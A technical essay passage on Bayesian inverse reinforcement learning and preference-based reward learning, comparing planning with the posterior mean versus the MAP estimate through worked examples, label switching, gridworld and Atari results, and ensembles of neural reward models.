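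When the answers come from several users, a different model is needed. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf holds fruit but is full, the top one is for cooked meals, and the bottom one is for toys, so two people may want different shelves. If a learner fits one linear reward to their pooled comparisons, the posterior still has a single peak, and the mean and the mode may agree closely on weights that match neither person. In simulations with 100 pairs of users, the typical error of the single reward stayed roughly constant as more answers came in, while the error of a model with two rewards fell.

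Pairwise comparisons may not be enough to separate the users. If one person picks A over B 90% of the time and another does so 10% of the time, and both answer equally often, the pooled answers split evenly, as they would for one indifferent person. Myers and colleagues therefore ask for rankings of K trajectories. A known theorem guarantees that such rankings can almost always identify M reward functions if M is at most ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋! (the brackets mean rounding down, and ! means factorial). Rankings of six trajectories are therefore enough for two users.

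### Swapped labels

A model with several reward functions can have extra posterior peaks simply because its components can be relabeled. The likelihood doesn't depend on which user is numbered first. If the prior also treats the components alike, swapping their labels leaves the posterior density unchanged, as *label.switching* (2015) explains. There are then at least two equivalent peaks with two components, and at least 120 with five.

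A chain that explores all the possible labelings of the components keeps swapping their labels. In a plot of the samples, component 1 jumps between two levels while component 2 jumps the other way, and the likelihood stays steady. *Overfitting Bayesian Mixture Models with an Unknown Number of Components* (2015) treats these jumps as evidence that the chain is mixing well. The average of component 1 therefore becomes less meaningful as the chain mixes better.

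### Choi and Kim's chain

Choi and Kim argue for the MAP estimate on different grounds. They point out that the mean averages over all reward functions, including infinitely many whose optimal policies contradict the demonstrations, so the average can contradict them too. They consider the MAP estimate more robust because it is a single point rather than an average.

The example has five states in a row, s₁ to s₅, with true rewards (0.1, 0, 0, 0, 1) and a discount factor of 0.9. Action a₁ moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. Action a₂ always leads to s₁. The expert chooses a₁ everywhere, which is optimal because it leads towards the large reward at s₅. The learner's inputs are the expert's action in every state and the fact that the three middle rewards are zero. It has to infer the two end rewards, R₁ and R₅, which both lie between 0 and 1.

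The expert's policy is optimal for some values of R₁ and R₅ and not for others. Let Vᵢ be the value of starting in sᵢ and always choosing a₁. In s₁ the alternative is to stay there, so a₁ is at least as good if V₂ ≥ V₁. To find the boundary, set V₂ = V₁ and assume that a move off either end leaves the agent where it is:

1. In s₁, V₁ = R₁ + 0.9V₁, so V₁ = V₂ = 10R₁.
2. In s₂, V₂ = 0.9(0.6V₃ + 0.4V₁), so V₃ = 11.85R₁.
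3. The same equation for s₃ and s₄ gives V₄ = 15.28R₁ and V₅ = 20.40R₁.
4. In s₅, V₅ = R₅ + 0.9(0.6V₅ + 0.4V₄), so R₅ = 3.88R₁.

The other states set weaker conditions, so the expert's policy is optimal whenever R₅ ≥ 3.88R₁. This region is a cone, because multiplying both rewards by the same positive number doesn't affect the condition. The true rewards have a ratio of 10 and lie well inside it.

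Choi and Kim first use normal priors centred on the true values, 0.1 for R₁ and 1 for R₅, both with standard deviation 1. The posterior mean falls outside the cone, and the optimal policy for it chooses a₂ in s₁. With uniform priors, the optimal policy for the posterior mean chooses a₂ in both s₁ and s₂. The MAP estimate gives the expert's policy with either set of priors.

The mistake in s₁ cuts the total reward by more than half. An agent that starts there and always chooses a₂ never leaves, so it collects a total of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.00 under the true rewards, compared with 2.14 for the expert's policy.

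Later work, such as *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), repeats the argument as a general reason to prefer the MAP estimate. But the example is better evidence about this particular posterior than about averaging in general.

### Why the mean left the cone

The priors are normal curves with standard deviation 1, centred on the true values of 0.1 and 1. Restricting them to values between 0 and 1 leaves them nearly flat, so their means move to 0.47 and 0.54 although their peaks stay at the true values. The MAP estimate therefore starts at the right answer, while the mean starts far outside the cone. The cone contains only about 16% of the prior probability, or 13% with uniform priors.

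The likelihood also treats the expert as noisy, although the expert never errs. Under the true rewards, a₁ is worth only 0.11 more than a₂ in s₁, so with β = 1 the model gives the expert a 53% chance of choosing a₁. β would have to be about 26 to raise that chance to 95%. If β is low, seeing a₁ in s₁ is only weak evidence against rewards outside the cone, so those rewards keep much of their probability.

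As β grows, the posterior approaches the prior restricted to the cone. The cone is convex, so the mean then has to lie inside it. With uniform priors, the mean would be at R₁ = 0.09 and R₅ = 0.67, a ratio of nearly 8. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) builds a model of this kind, in which the observed actions rule out every part of a normal prior that contradicts them. It computes a MAP estimate, but the mean of the same posterior would also reproduce the expert's actions. The effect of contradictory reward functions on the mean depends on how much probability they have, not on how many there are, even if there are infinitely many.

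The MAP estimate can't leave the cone in this example, whatever β is. When every observed action is a₁, the likelihood rises as R₅ grows and as R₁ shrinks. The prior peaks at (0.1, 1), so the MAP estimate has R₅ = 1 and R₁ between 0 and 0.1. With uniform priors it is (0, 1). This is a real advantage of the mode when an expert is perfect and the learner doesn't know it, much like the robustness to a wrong β that Milli and colleagues proved for the maximum-likelihood estimate. (Choi and Kim's gridworld experiments also favour the MAP estimate, and they need a separate look.)

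### A compromise that no sample would choose

The mean can also lead to a different choice from every sample, even when the posterior is correct. Suppose the weights are (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and the robot has three options: x with features (1, 0), y with (0, 1) and z with (0.6, 0.6). The user would choose x under the first weights and y under the second, and never z. The mean is (0.5, 0.5), which gives x and y a reward of 0.5 each and z a reward of 0.6, so a planner that uses the mean chooses z.

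This is consistent with Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, which guarantees the lowest average loss over the posterior but not agreement with the user in each case. Option z has a certain loss of 0.4, while option x has a loss of either 0 or 1, with an average of 0.5. A designer who only wants to match the user's own choice as often as possible should take x or y, each of which will match it half the time.

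The planner chooses a compromise only if it scores well enough under both weight vectors. If z had features (0.4, 0.4), the mean would rank it below x and y. In the banana example, one person might want the top shelf and another the bottom, but a banana placed on the middle shelf could knock other fruit off. If both people dislike that, the mean weights penalise it too. Averaging rewards doesn't have the same effect as averaging the robot's movements towards the top and bottom shelves, which could put the banana on the middle one.

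The user may want the compromise. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) considers reward functions that conflict because some of them are wrong, and notes that the true trade-off may lie between them. If the true weights are (0.5, 0.5), option z is best, although neither (1, 0) nor (0, 1) favours it.

Disagreement with the data is strong evidence of a mistake only if the data contain no errors. In Choi and Kim's chain, the expert's actions are known to be optimal, so a reward function that contradicts them is wrong. But preference data are usually inconsistent. For example, when a person picks the trajectory with more of a feature in four of five comparisons, the mean and the mode of that feature's weight are both positive, and both contradict the fifth answer.

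### Repairs for a wrong posterior

If the expert is reliable but many samples contradict the demonstrations, β is probably too low. *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2014) gives β a gamma prior and estimates it together with the rewards. For optimal experts in a grid world, the estimate was much higher than the paper's default of 1. With β fixed at 1, less reward was lost for moderately careless experts than for more careful or more careless ones. Sampling β together with the rewards can correct the posterior mean in the same way. Treating the expert's actions as strict constraints is riskier, because one mistake can rule out the true rewards.

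A prior that is too broad needs a different repair. The designer can detect this problem before looking at any data by averaging draws from the prior, with all limits applied, and planning with the result. In the chain, this check would have exposed the problem, because the prior means of 0.47 and 0.54 make a₂ the best action in s₁. A beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9 would better express the intended belief about R₁, because it stays between 0 and 1 and has a mean of 0.1. A designer who doesn't know enough to choose such a prior can infer the mean and spread of each weight's prior from the demonstrations too, as Choi and Kim do. More data also helps, because the likelihood then outweighs the prior.

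Averaging across swapped labels is an error. Suppose two users have the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and give 60% and 40% of the answers. If the chain lists them in each order half the time, both components average to (0.5, 0.5) and both shares to 50%. A robot that serves the first user with these weights chooses z and loses 0.4. In the compromise example, the same average reflected real uncertainty about one person, but here the samples identify both users' weights exactly and averaging discards that information.

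Myers and colleagues mention both the maximum-likelihood estimate and the expectation as ways to summarise their posterior, and use the maximum-likelihood estimate in their experiments. Their prior treats the components alike, so the exact expectation would give every user the same weights. The maximum-likelihood estimate avoids this problem because it is a single point with one set of labels.

To use the mean, one first has to relabel the samples:

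1. Take the sample with the highest density as a reference.
2. For every other sample, try each order of its components and keep the one closest to the reference.
3. Average each component over the relabelled samples.

*Bayesian mixture of Plackett-Luce models for partially ranked data* (2015) similarly relabels its samples before estimating anything from them. Relabeling works poorly if the model has more components than there are distinct users, since the surplus components overlap with others or stay empty. The right number is often unknown, so Myers and colleagues suggest fitting models with different numbers of components and comparing them. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) uses a Dirichlet process mixture, which doesn't fix the number in advance.

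Relabelling also can't fix a chain that explored the peaks badly. *Folded Transport MCMC* (2026) makes this objection and instead restricts sampling to a region that contains only one of the equivalent labellings. With five components, this leaves one peak instead of 120.

*Introduction to finite mixtures* (2017) argues that a mixture model can unambiguously estimate only quantities that don't depend on how its components are labeled. One is the average reward across users. To calculate it in each sample, we multiply each component's reward weights by its share and add the results. For the two users above, this gives 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0.4) in either order, which is the right vector for a robot that has to serve both users with a single policy.

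## What the experiments found

For a single user, planning with the posterior mean should lose the least reward on average if the posterior is right, the chain has run long enough and the planner finds the best policy. An experiment tests all three conditions at once. Few studies have trained policies on both estimates from the same posterior, and tests from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. The comparisons below date from 2011, 2019 and 2020 and are best read as historical results.

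### Demonstrations in gridworlds

Choi and Kim simulated an expert in grids of 24 × 24 and 32 × 32 cells, where three moves in ten fail and go in a random direction. They divided each grid into square regions and gave each region one weight, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. The learner received 10 trajectories of 50 steps, and the results are averages over 10 such data sets.

Both estimates used the same likelihood and the same prior, which was either uniform or the normal distribution that had generated the true weights. The experiments computed the mean from Markov chain samples and the MAP estimate by gradient ascent. The MAP estimate here is therefore a peak of the posterior, possibly only a local one, rather than the most likely sample. The weight error is the distance between the estimated and true weights.

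| Weights | Prior | Weight error, mean | Weight error, MAP | Policy loss, mean | Policy loss, MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | Uniform | 3.27 | 4.45 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| 64 | Uniform | 3.78 | 5.68 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| 144 | Uniform | 5.67 | 8.46 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 256 | Uniform | 7.89 | 10.50 | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| 36 | True | 0.86 | 0.83 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| 64 | True | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 144 | True | 1.36 | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
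| 256 | True | 1.71 | 1.62 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The MAP estimate had lower policy loss than the posterior mean in seven of the eight settings. Under the uniform prior, the mean had lower weight error in all four settings, although Choi and Kim write that the MAP estimate was consistently better on both measures.

Weight error was a poor guide to policy loss. With 36 weights, an older method called maximum margin planning had a weight error of 0.85, about as low as the two Bayesian estimates under the true prior, but a policy loss of 10.74. A method that matches the expert's actions directly had a weight error of 3.77 and a policy loss of 0.15. One reason is that the weight vectors had no fixed length, so an estimate with the right direction but the wrong length counts as a large error.

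### Why the mean should not have lost

Under the true prior, the posterior mean had a larger weight error than the most likely sample in all four settings, by 7% to 11% in squared distance. An exact posterior mean can't do worse on average, because it has the lowest expected squared error of any estimate when the weights come from the prior and the data from the likelihood. The table gives unsquared distances, for which this guarantee isn't exact, but with this many weights the difference is slight. So there was a problem with the sampling or the likelihood, or the result is due to chance.

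Sampling error could account for the whole excess of 7% to 11%. Averaging a chain's samples adds 1/n_eff of the posterior variance to the squared error, where n_eff is the effective sample size. If the exact mean and the mode nearly coincide, the excess corresponds to an n_eff of only 9 to 14. That is plausible for this chain, which had to solve a planning problem at every step. Choi and Kim found that the chain took far longer to converge than gradient ascent, and they have no results for the mean with 576 or 1,024 weights, where gradient ascent still worked.

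The mean's result on the 36-weight grid also looks suspicious. Replacing the uniform prior with the true one raised the mean's policy loss from 1.38 to 2.21, but with an exact posterior and the right likelihood, the true prior can't raise the expected loss. The MAP estimate has its largest advantage over the mean in this setting, where the mean's result is least credible.

As in the five-state chain, the likelihood was built for an expert who makes mistakes, but the expert made none. A comparison with guessing zero for every weight suggests that this mismatch made the estimates worse here too. The paper gives the variance of the true weights as 0.1, but the errors fit a standard deviation of 0.1 much better. With 1,024 weights, a standard deviation of 0.1 would give the true vector a typical length of 3.2, and the MAP estimate's error was 3.17. If that is the right value, guessing zero would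 have had errors of about 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 in the four settings with the true prior, lower than either estimate's. When the prior and likelihood are correct, an exact posterior mean can't do worse than that guess on average.

The gridworld results have no standard errors, so it is harder to tell whether they are due to chance. If each setting were an independent coin toss, one of the two estimates would win at least seven of the eight about 7% of the time. But the settings aren't independent, because the two priors share the same grid sizes and probably the same data.

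The choice of likelihood sometimes mattered more than the choice of estimate. With 36 weights and the true prior, switching from the mean to the MAP estimate lowered the weight error from 0.86 to 0.83. Switching to a likelihood based on how closely the learned policy matches the expert's action frequencies lowered it to 0.48, and the policy loss stayed almost the same (0.17).

### A race track

Choi and Kim ran a second comparison on a simulated race track, using 10 data sets of 5 trajectories each. This problem has only five weights, so a chain should have less trouble with it. The fast expert's weights are 1 for reaching the goal, 0.1 for high speed and 0 for everything else.

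| | Goal weight | High-speed weight | Steps to goal | Steps at high speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1.00 | 0.10 | 20.4 | 12.4 |
| Mean | 0.96 | 0.32 | 33.0 | 22.2 |
| MAP | 1.00 | 0.29 | 24.8 | 16.0 |

The differences in the number of steps between the two estimates are statistically significant at the 95% level. Yet the two average weight vectors are only about 2 degrees apart, and they are 18 and 16 degrees from the true weight vector. In both estimates, the weight on high speed is about three times its true value. When the speed weight is large enough relative to the goal weight, driving fast and delaying the goal yields more reward than reaching it sooner. Near that threshold, a small change in the weights can change the policy a lot.

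The MAP estimate appears to have done better than the posterior mean, with help from the prior. The prior for the goal weight peaks at exactly 1, the true value, and the MAP estimate stayed there in every data set. With a second, slower expert, both estimates led to the expert's policy.

### Atari games with preferences

Brown and Niekum made the first of two comparisons that used preferences and not demonstrations of optimal behaviour. They took 12 ranked recordings of each game, ran a chain of 100,000 steps over 65 weights, and trained one agent on the mean reward and another on the MAP reward. The agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and never saw the game score. Brown and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2020 with new features and a chain of 200,000 steps. Each score is an average over 30 games:

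| Game | Best recording | Mean, 2019 | MAP, 2019 | Mean, 2020 | MAP, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 878.7 | 1,842.6 | 5,504.7 | 5,870.3 |
| Breakout | 32 | 392.5 | 419.7 | 390.7 | 393.1 |
| Enduro | 84 | 450.1 | 569.7 | 487.7 | 135.0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 967.3 | 570.7 | 734.7 | 606.0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,437.5 | 1,440.2 | 1,118.8 | 961.3 |

In the 2019 experiments, the MAP reward scored higher than the mean in four games, though by only 0.2% in Space Invaders, and the mean scored higher in Seaquest. In the 2020 experiments, the mean scored higher in three games and the MAP reward in two. In Enduro, the MAP reward scored 27% higher than the mean in 2019 but less than a third as much in 2020.

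The 2020 paper is inconsistent about which scores belong to which estimate. Two tables in its appendix give the same ten scores as the main table, but with the labels "mean" and "MAP" swapped. The main table, used here, is probably right, because Brown and colleagues also evaluated the two policies separately, and those results agree with it where the gaps are large. In those evaluations, the mean policy scored 497 in Enduro, 722 in Seaquest and 1,144 in Space Invaders, and the MAP policy scored 134, 607 and 928. However, a sentence in the appendix describes the MAP policy as better in Enduro. If the main table is wrong, the MAP reward did better in three of the paper's five games.

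### Did the agents optimise their rewards?

The theorem in favour of the mean assumes a perfect planner. The 2019 data can be used to check this assumption, because Brown and Niekum also computed each policy's average return over all the samples. This average is the policy's return under the mean reward, so a policy that is optimal for the mean reward must score at least as high as the one trained on the MAP reward.

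| Game | Policy trained on the mean | Policy trained on the MAP reward |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 97.4 | 76.7 |
| Breakout | 88.1 | 2,030.4 |
| Enduro | 164.1 | 208.6 |
| Seaquest | 63.1 | 56.8 |
| Space Invaders | 257.2 | 246.2 |

In Breakout, the agent trained on the MAP reward collected 23 times as much of the mean reward as the agent trained on the mean reward itself, and a policy that does nothing collected even more. In Enduro, the MAP-trained agent also collected more of the mean reward than the agent trained on it. So two of the MAP reward's four wins came in games where, by this measure, PPO had not found the best policy for the mean reward.

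Part of the reason may be that PPO usually discounts later rewards, while these totals don't. An agent that discounts heavily gains little from prolonging a game, and the MAP agent's games of Breakout averaged about 29,800 steps, compared with about 3,250 for the mean agent's. Neither agent was maximising the quantity in the theorem.

In Beam Rider, however, the agent trained on the mean collected more of the mean reward but scored less than half as many points in the game as the agent trained on the most likely sample. Collecting more reward doesn't help if the reward is wrong, and the mean evidently rewarded something other than points. That counts against this posterior, but a single game can't show whether averaging made the problem worse. In Seaquest, the agent trained on the mean collected more of the mean reward and also scored more points.

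The 2020 results pass the same check in the two games where Brown and colleagues report both numbers. In Enduro, the average return over the samples was 1,207 for the mean policy and 395 for the MAP policy. In Space Invaders, it was 417 for the mean policy and 360 for the MAP policy. This is another reason to trust the labels in the main table.

The two rewards may also have differed in scale, since averaging shortens the weight vector. Neither paper mentions scaling the mean back up before training, and both used the learned reward in PPO without normalising it. If the mean was not scaled back up, the agent trained on it received smaller rewards, so any entropy bonus had more influence. Some versions of PPO rescale their learning signal internally, which would remove most of this effect.

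### Games are not training runs

The 2020 paper gives the standard deviation over the 30 games, which is enough to compute a standard error for each gap between the mean and the MAP policy:

| Game | Mean minus MAP, 2020 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | −366 | 521 |
| Breakout | −2 | 15 |
| Enduro | +353 | 17 |
| Seaquest | +129 | 10 |
| Space Invaders | +158 | 114 |

Only Enduro and Seaquest show a clear difference, and the posterior mean scored higher in both. But these errors measure how much one trained policy's score varies between episodes, not how much results vary between training runs. A second run of PPO on the same reward can produce a noticeably different policy, and neither paper reports the number of runs per reward.

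If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20% of the average score, and each estimate gets one run, the gap between the two estimates' scores has a standard deviation of about 28%. A gap would have to reach about 57% to be two standard deviations from zero. Of the ten gaps in the two papers, only Beam Rider in 2019 (71%) and Enduro in 2020 (113%) are that large, and they favour opposite estimates. An experimenter would need about 32 runs per estimate to detect a true gap of 10% under the same assumption.

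Both papers also list scores for T-REX, a method that fits a whole reward network by maximum likelihood. In the 2019 comparison, it scored higher than both estimates in Beam Rider (3,336) and Enduro (587) and lower than both in Breakout (221) and Space Invaders (1,033). These scores are not a clean test of a fully optimised maximum, even though the 2019 features came from the T-REX networks. T-REX passes its rewards through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that limits their range, before training the agent. *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, 2020) also describes T-REX's Atari scores as the best average among three training runs, which gives it an advantage over a method that had a single run.

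### What the "MAP" reward was

Both Atari papers describe the chain in detail but mention no optimiser for the weights, so their MAP reward was most likely the state with the highest posterior probability that the chain visited. With 64 or 65 weights, such a sample typically lies several posterior standard deviations from the mode. These experiments therefore compare the mean with the most likely sample and provide little evidence about the mode.

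That makes the close results more surprising, since in a well-behaved posterior of this size the most likely sample should do clearly worse than the mean. Most samples may have led to similar policies, or the posterior may have been wrong in ways that worsened the mean's results as much as any sample's. Training noise could also have hidden a real difference.

The first 5,000 steps of the 2020 chain were discarded, but Brown and Niekum don't mention discarding any in 2019. If they kept all 100,000 steps and the first 5,000 were unrepresentative, those steps would make up 5% of the average but hardly affect the search for the best sample. That could have put the mean at a slight disadvantage, though the effect seems too small to explain the result in Beam Rider. They plotted three randomly chosen weights out of 65 for Breakout, and the chain appeared to mix quickly, which is some reassurance,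 but only about those three weights.

The effective sample sizes can be estimated roughly from the proposals. Both chains mostly used noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 per weight, but under different norms:

1. In 2020 the vectors had an L2 norm of one. Noise in 64 weights has a typical length of 0.005 × √64 = 0.04, so each accepted step turned the vector by about 2.3 degrees.
2. On a flat posterior the chain would accept every step, and the correlation between neighbouring samples would be 1/√(1 + 0.04²), or 0.9992.
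3. The 195,000 steps after the warm-up would then be worth about 195,000 × 0.0008/2, or roughly 80 independent draws.
4. In 2019 the vectors had an L1 norm of one, which makes a typical vector with 65 weights only about 0.16 long in the L2 norm. The same noise turned it by about 15 degrees, and 100,000 steps would be worth about 1,600 independent draws.

A real posterior is narrower, so the chain needs fewer steps to cross it but rejects more of them. But even 80 draws would add only about 1% to the expected squared error of the mean. Sampling error is a likely explanation for the gridworld results, but a much weaker one for the Atari results.

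### What the features contributed

In 2019 the features came from networks that T-REX had already fitted by maximum likelihood to rankings of the same 12 recordings. The chain then reused those rankings to infer the weights. This could favour the most likely sample, because the features were shaped to make one set of weights fit the rankings very well. It could also shrink the gap between the two choices, if most of the features measured much the same thing. Brown and Niekum suspected that the features were overfitted to the rankings, because the posterior ranked policies poorly in some games.

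For the 2020 features, Brown and colleagues added training tasks that don't depend on the rankings, such as predicting the next frame or the action between two frames. The MAP reward won in two games, down from four. This is consistent with the earlier features having favoured the MAP reward, but the chain, the norm and the prior also changed, and three of the five differences in 2020 were within the noise.

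An experiment in the 2020 appendix isolates the effect of the features better. With features trained only on the rankings, the mean and MAP scores differed by at most 12% in any game. With features trained only on the other tasks, both rewards scored zero in Enduro and under 200 in Beam Rider. With features trained on both, both rewards scored over 5,500 in Beam Rider. The labels in this appendix table are among those in doubt, but the size of the gaps doesn't depend on them. A developer with limited time would probably have gained more from improving the features than from choosing better between the two estimates.

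### Default choices in robotics

Robotics researchers who learn rewards from preferences usually treat the choice of estimate as a detail, and the posterior mean is a common default. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh use it, as do Mindermann and colleagues, who justify it by its expected policy loss. Myers and colleagues use the maximum-likelihood estimate for their mixtures of users.

Brown and colleagues used both the most likely sample and the posterior mean for Atari, but only the mean in their own gridworlds, and did not explain the difference. For the gridworlds, they generated 100 random 6 × 6 grids with four features and planned with the mean reward. The average policy loss fell from 1.779 with 2 ranked recordings of random behaviour to 0.019 with 10 and 0.006 with 30.

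Those gridworlds would have suited a comparison far better than Atari. With four weights, the most likely sample is close to the mode, planning is fast, and the true policy loss is known exactly. Planning with the MAP reward as well would have given 100 paired results for each number of recordings, with no noise from reinforcement learning.

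## Neural reward models: average the outputs or pick one network

In the Atari experiments, all samples shared one frozen network and differed only in the weights of its last layer. If each sample is a complete neural network, averaging the parameters is different from averaging the rewards, and usually only averaging the rewards makes sense.

### Parameters and outputs

Suppose a small network computes a reward from a car's speed s and its closeness c to other cars, neither of which can be negative. Its first hidden unit outputs s, its second outputs c, and the output layer gives them weights of 1 and −2, so the reward is s − 2c. A second network has the same hidden units in the opposite order, with output weights −2 and 1, so it computes the same reward. If we average the two networks' parameters one by one, both hidden units compute (s + c)/2 and both output weights are −0.5. The reward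 becomes −0.5s − 0.5c, which penalises speed even though both original networks reward it.

Networks trained from different random starting points order their hidden units differently. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) uses reward networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. The units in such a network can be reordered in (64!)², or about 10¹⁷⁸, ways without changing the reward it computes. This is the same problem as swapped labels. If the prior treats the units alike, the exact posterior mean of the parameters is the same for every unit in a layer, so the layer acts like a single unit.

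Averaging the outputs avoids this. For M networks, the mean reward is

r̄(x) = (r₁(x) + r₂(x) + … + r_M(x)) / M,

and the order of the hidden units doesn't affect it. Planning with this mean reward still gives the lowest expected policy loss, since that result doesn't need a reward that is linear in its parameters. Output averaging costs M network evaluations per state. That is cheap in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings, because the program can score every recorded state once before training starts.

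Parameter averaging can work for networks that start from the same trained model and change only a little during fine-tuning, because their hidden units keep the same roles. Let θ₀ be the shared starting point and δₘ the change in network m. For small changes,

r(x; θ₀ + δₘ) ≈ r(x; θ₀) + ∇r(x; θ₀)·δₘ.

The right side is linear in δₘ, so averaging the parameters gives nearly the same reward as averaging the outputs. The error grows with the square of the parameter changes. Suppose the reward is v × a × s, with v = a = 1 at the start, and fine-tuning produces one network with v = a = 1.1 and another with v = a = 0.9. Their outputs average 1.01s, and the network with averaged parameters gives 1.00s. If fine-tuning instead produces networks with v = a = 1.5 and v = a = 0.5, their outputs average 1.25s, and the network with averaged parameters still gives 1.00s.

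*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes the usual reward model for a language model as a pretrained network with a new, randomly initialized output layer. To stay within the exception, all the networks should start with the same random output layer. If only that layer changes in training, averaging the networks' weights gives the same rewards as averaging their outputs. Otherwise, it is worth scoring a few hundred held-out answers both ways before replacing several networks with one.

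### Remove the offsets, then match the scales

Because only reward differences enter the Bradley–Terry likelihood, a network can add any number to all its scores for one prompt without changing it. This offset can differ between prompts and between networks. The scale can differ too, for example because one network trained for longer on answers that were all consistent. For language model rewards, this procedure removes both differences:

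1. Score a fixed set of answers to each prompt with every network, and subtract each network's average for that prompt.
2. Pool the centred scores over many prompts and divide each network's scores by their standard deviation.
3. Average the results over the networks.

Suppose two networks score three answers to one prompt. To keep the example short, the standard deviations come from these three answers alone.

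| Answer | Network 1 | Network 2 | Average of raw scores | Average after steps 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 112 | −1.0 | 55.5 | −0.08 |
| b | 106 | 1.0 | 53.5 | 0.46 |
| c | 100 | 0.6 | 50.3 | −0.38 |

The raw average ranks the answers a, b, c, as network 1 does. Network 2 ranks a last, but its scores span only 2 points, compared with 12 for network 1, so it has almost no influence on the average. After each network's scores are centred and scaled, the average ranks b first, which is the best answer for network 2 and the second best for network 1.

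Subtracting the offsets alone wouldn't change the ranking, because it shifts all three averages equally. The offsets matter when we divide by a measure of size that includes them. If we skip step 1 and divide each network's raw scores by their root mean square (106.1 for network 1 and 0.89 for network 2), the averages for a, b and c are −0.04, 1.06 and 0.81. This gives network 2's ranking of b, c, a, because the offset of about 100 makes network 1's divisor so large that its differences almost disappear. A standard deviation pooled over many prompts has the same problem if each prompt has its own offset.

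A robot's reward needs more care, because the robot's actions determine which states it reaches next. Subtracting a different number in every state can change the best policy. Subtracting the same constant from all states is safer, because comparisons between segments of equal length can't determine a constant added at every time step. But this can still change the best policy if an episode can end early, since adding a positive constant rewards the robot for prolonging the episode.

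*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) fixes the offset by making the rewards of all trajectories sum to zero. Each trajectory's reward is then the log odds that a person prefers it to an average trajectory. The paper does not change the scale, which is reasonable when all the rewards come from one likelihood with a known β. Networks sampled from a single posterior with a known β also share a scale, so applying step 2 to them would discard information about strength of preference.

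*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on naive averaging. It compares one reward fitted jointly to comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stop signals with the average of separate reward models, each trained on one type of feedback. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is roughly the best policy under the true reward, the averaged rewards scored 54.9 and 47.3 in two grid worlds and 59.9 in a lunar landing task. In the main results, the joint reward scored 100.0, 95.3 and 93.5. Baur and colleagues attribute the gap partly to mismatched reward scales, but each separate model also saw only one type of feedback, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of scale.

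### What five networks reveal about a posterior

A common method is to train five networks from different random starting points, showing each one the data in a different order. If these were independent draws from the posterior, their average would estimate the mean reward well, with an expected squared error only 1.2 times that of the exact mean.

Five draws contain much less information about the rest of the posterior. If the rewards are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the sample standard deviation. If a separate peak has a fifth of the probability, all five draws miss it about a third of the time. Five draws also can't identify the mode of a distribution over thousands of parameters.

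However, separately trained networks aren't draws from the posterior, because each training run moves towards a peak of the posterior. The one-weight posterior from earlier has a standard deviation of 0.93, but five training runs on it would all end at the mode, 0.916, with no spread. Neural networks do reach different solutions, but how often they reach each one depends on the training algorithm as well as the posterior. Xu and colleagues object that no one has properly explained how disagreement within an ensemble relates to uncertainty about people's preferences.

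More networks help somewhat. After 60 questions, Zhou and Biyik found that the log-likelihood of held-out answers was −0.518 for an ensemble of 5 networks and −0.308 for one of 100. In natural logarithms, these figures correspond to typical probabilities of 60% and 73% for the observed answer. The improvement was uneven, with ensembles of 15 to 75 networks scoring between −0.538 and −0.462. Each figure comes from only three runs.

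Xu and colleagues' experiments contain the closest thing to a test of an ensemble against a single network. In three simulated mazes, they trained one policy on a single maximum-likelihood reward network and another on an ensemble of five, without any penalty for risk in either case. These are the average rewards and their standard deviations:

| Maze | One network | Five networks |
|---|---|---|
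| 1 | 30.8 ± 27.4 | 40.7 ± 18.6 |
| 2 | 63.2 ± 5.0 | 64.0 ± 6.4 |
| 3 | 64.2 ± 11.9 | 68.6 ± 7.5 |

The ensemble did better in every maze. But if the standard deviations describe variation between the four training runs, each gap is smaller than its standard error. The results are consistent with either a modest benefit from averaging or none.

### Keeping the network with the best validation likelihood

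Another option is to test each network on held-out comparisons and keep the one that gives the answers the highest likelihood. This reliably catches a failed training run but is less useful for ranking networks of similar quality. Suppose the difference between two networks' log-likelihoods has a standard deviation of 0.5 per answer. With 200 held-out answers, the average difference has a standard error of 0.035, so the test can't distinguish a network with an average log-likelihood of −0.50 from one with −0.47.

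Because ln σ is concave, the averaged reward is guaranteed to predict any set of answers at least as well as the networks do on average, measured by log-likelihood. Suppose the answer a person preferred leads by 3 under one network and trails by 1 under another. The networks' log-likelihoods are −0.05 and −1.31, which average −0.68, while the averaged reward gives a lead of 1 and a log-likelihood of −0.31. The first network alone still predicts better than the averaged reward, so keeping only one network can be right if it is clearly best on plenty of held-out data.

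Validation is also a weak test of how a network scores situations that don't occur in the held-out comparisons, and training may steer the policy toward those situations. If the chosen network overrates an unfamiliar state by 5, the policy is trained on the whole error. Averaging that network with four others reduces the error to 1 if the others are right, but leaves it at 5 if they all make the same mistake. A sensible compromise is to use validation likelihood to discard the networks that are clearly worse and then average the rest.

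### Sampling only the last layer

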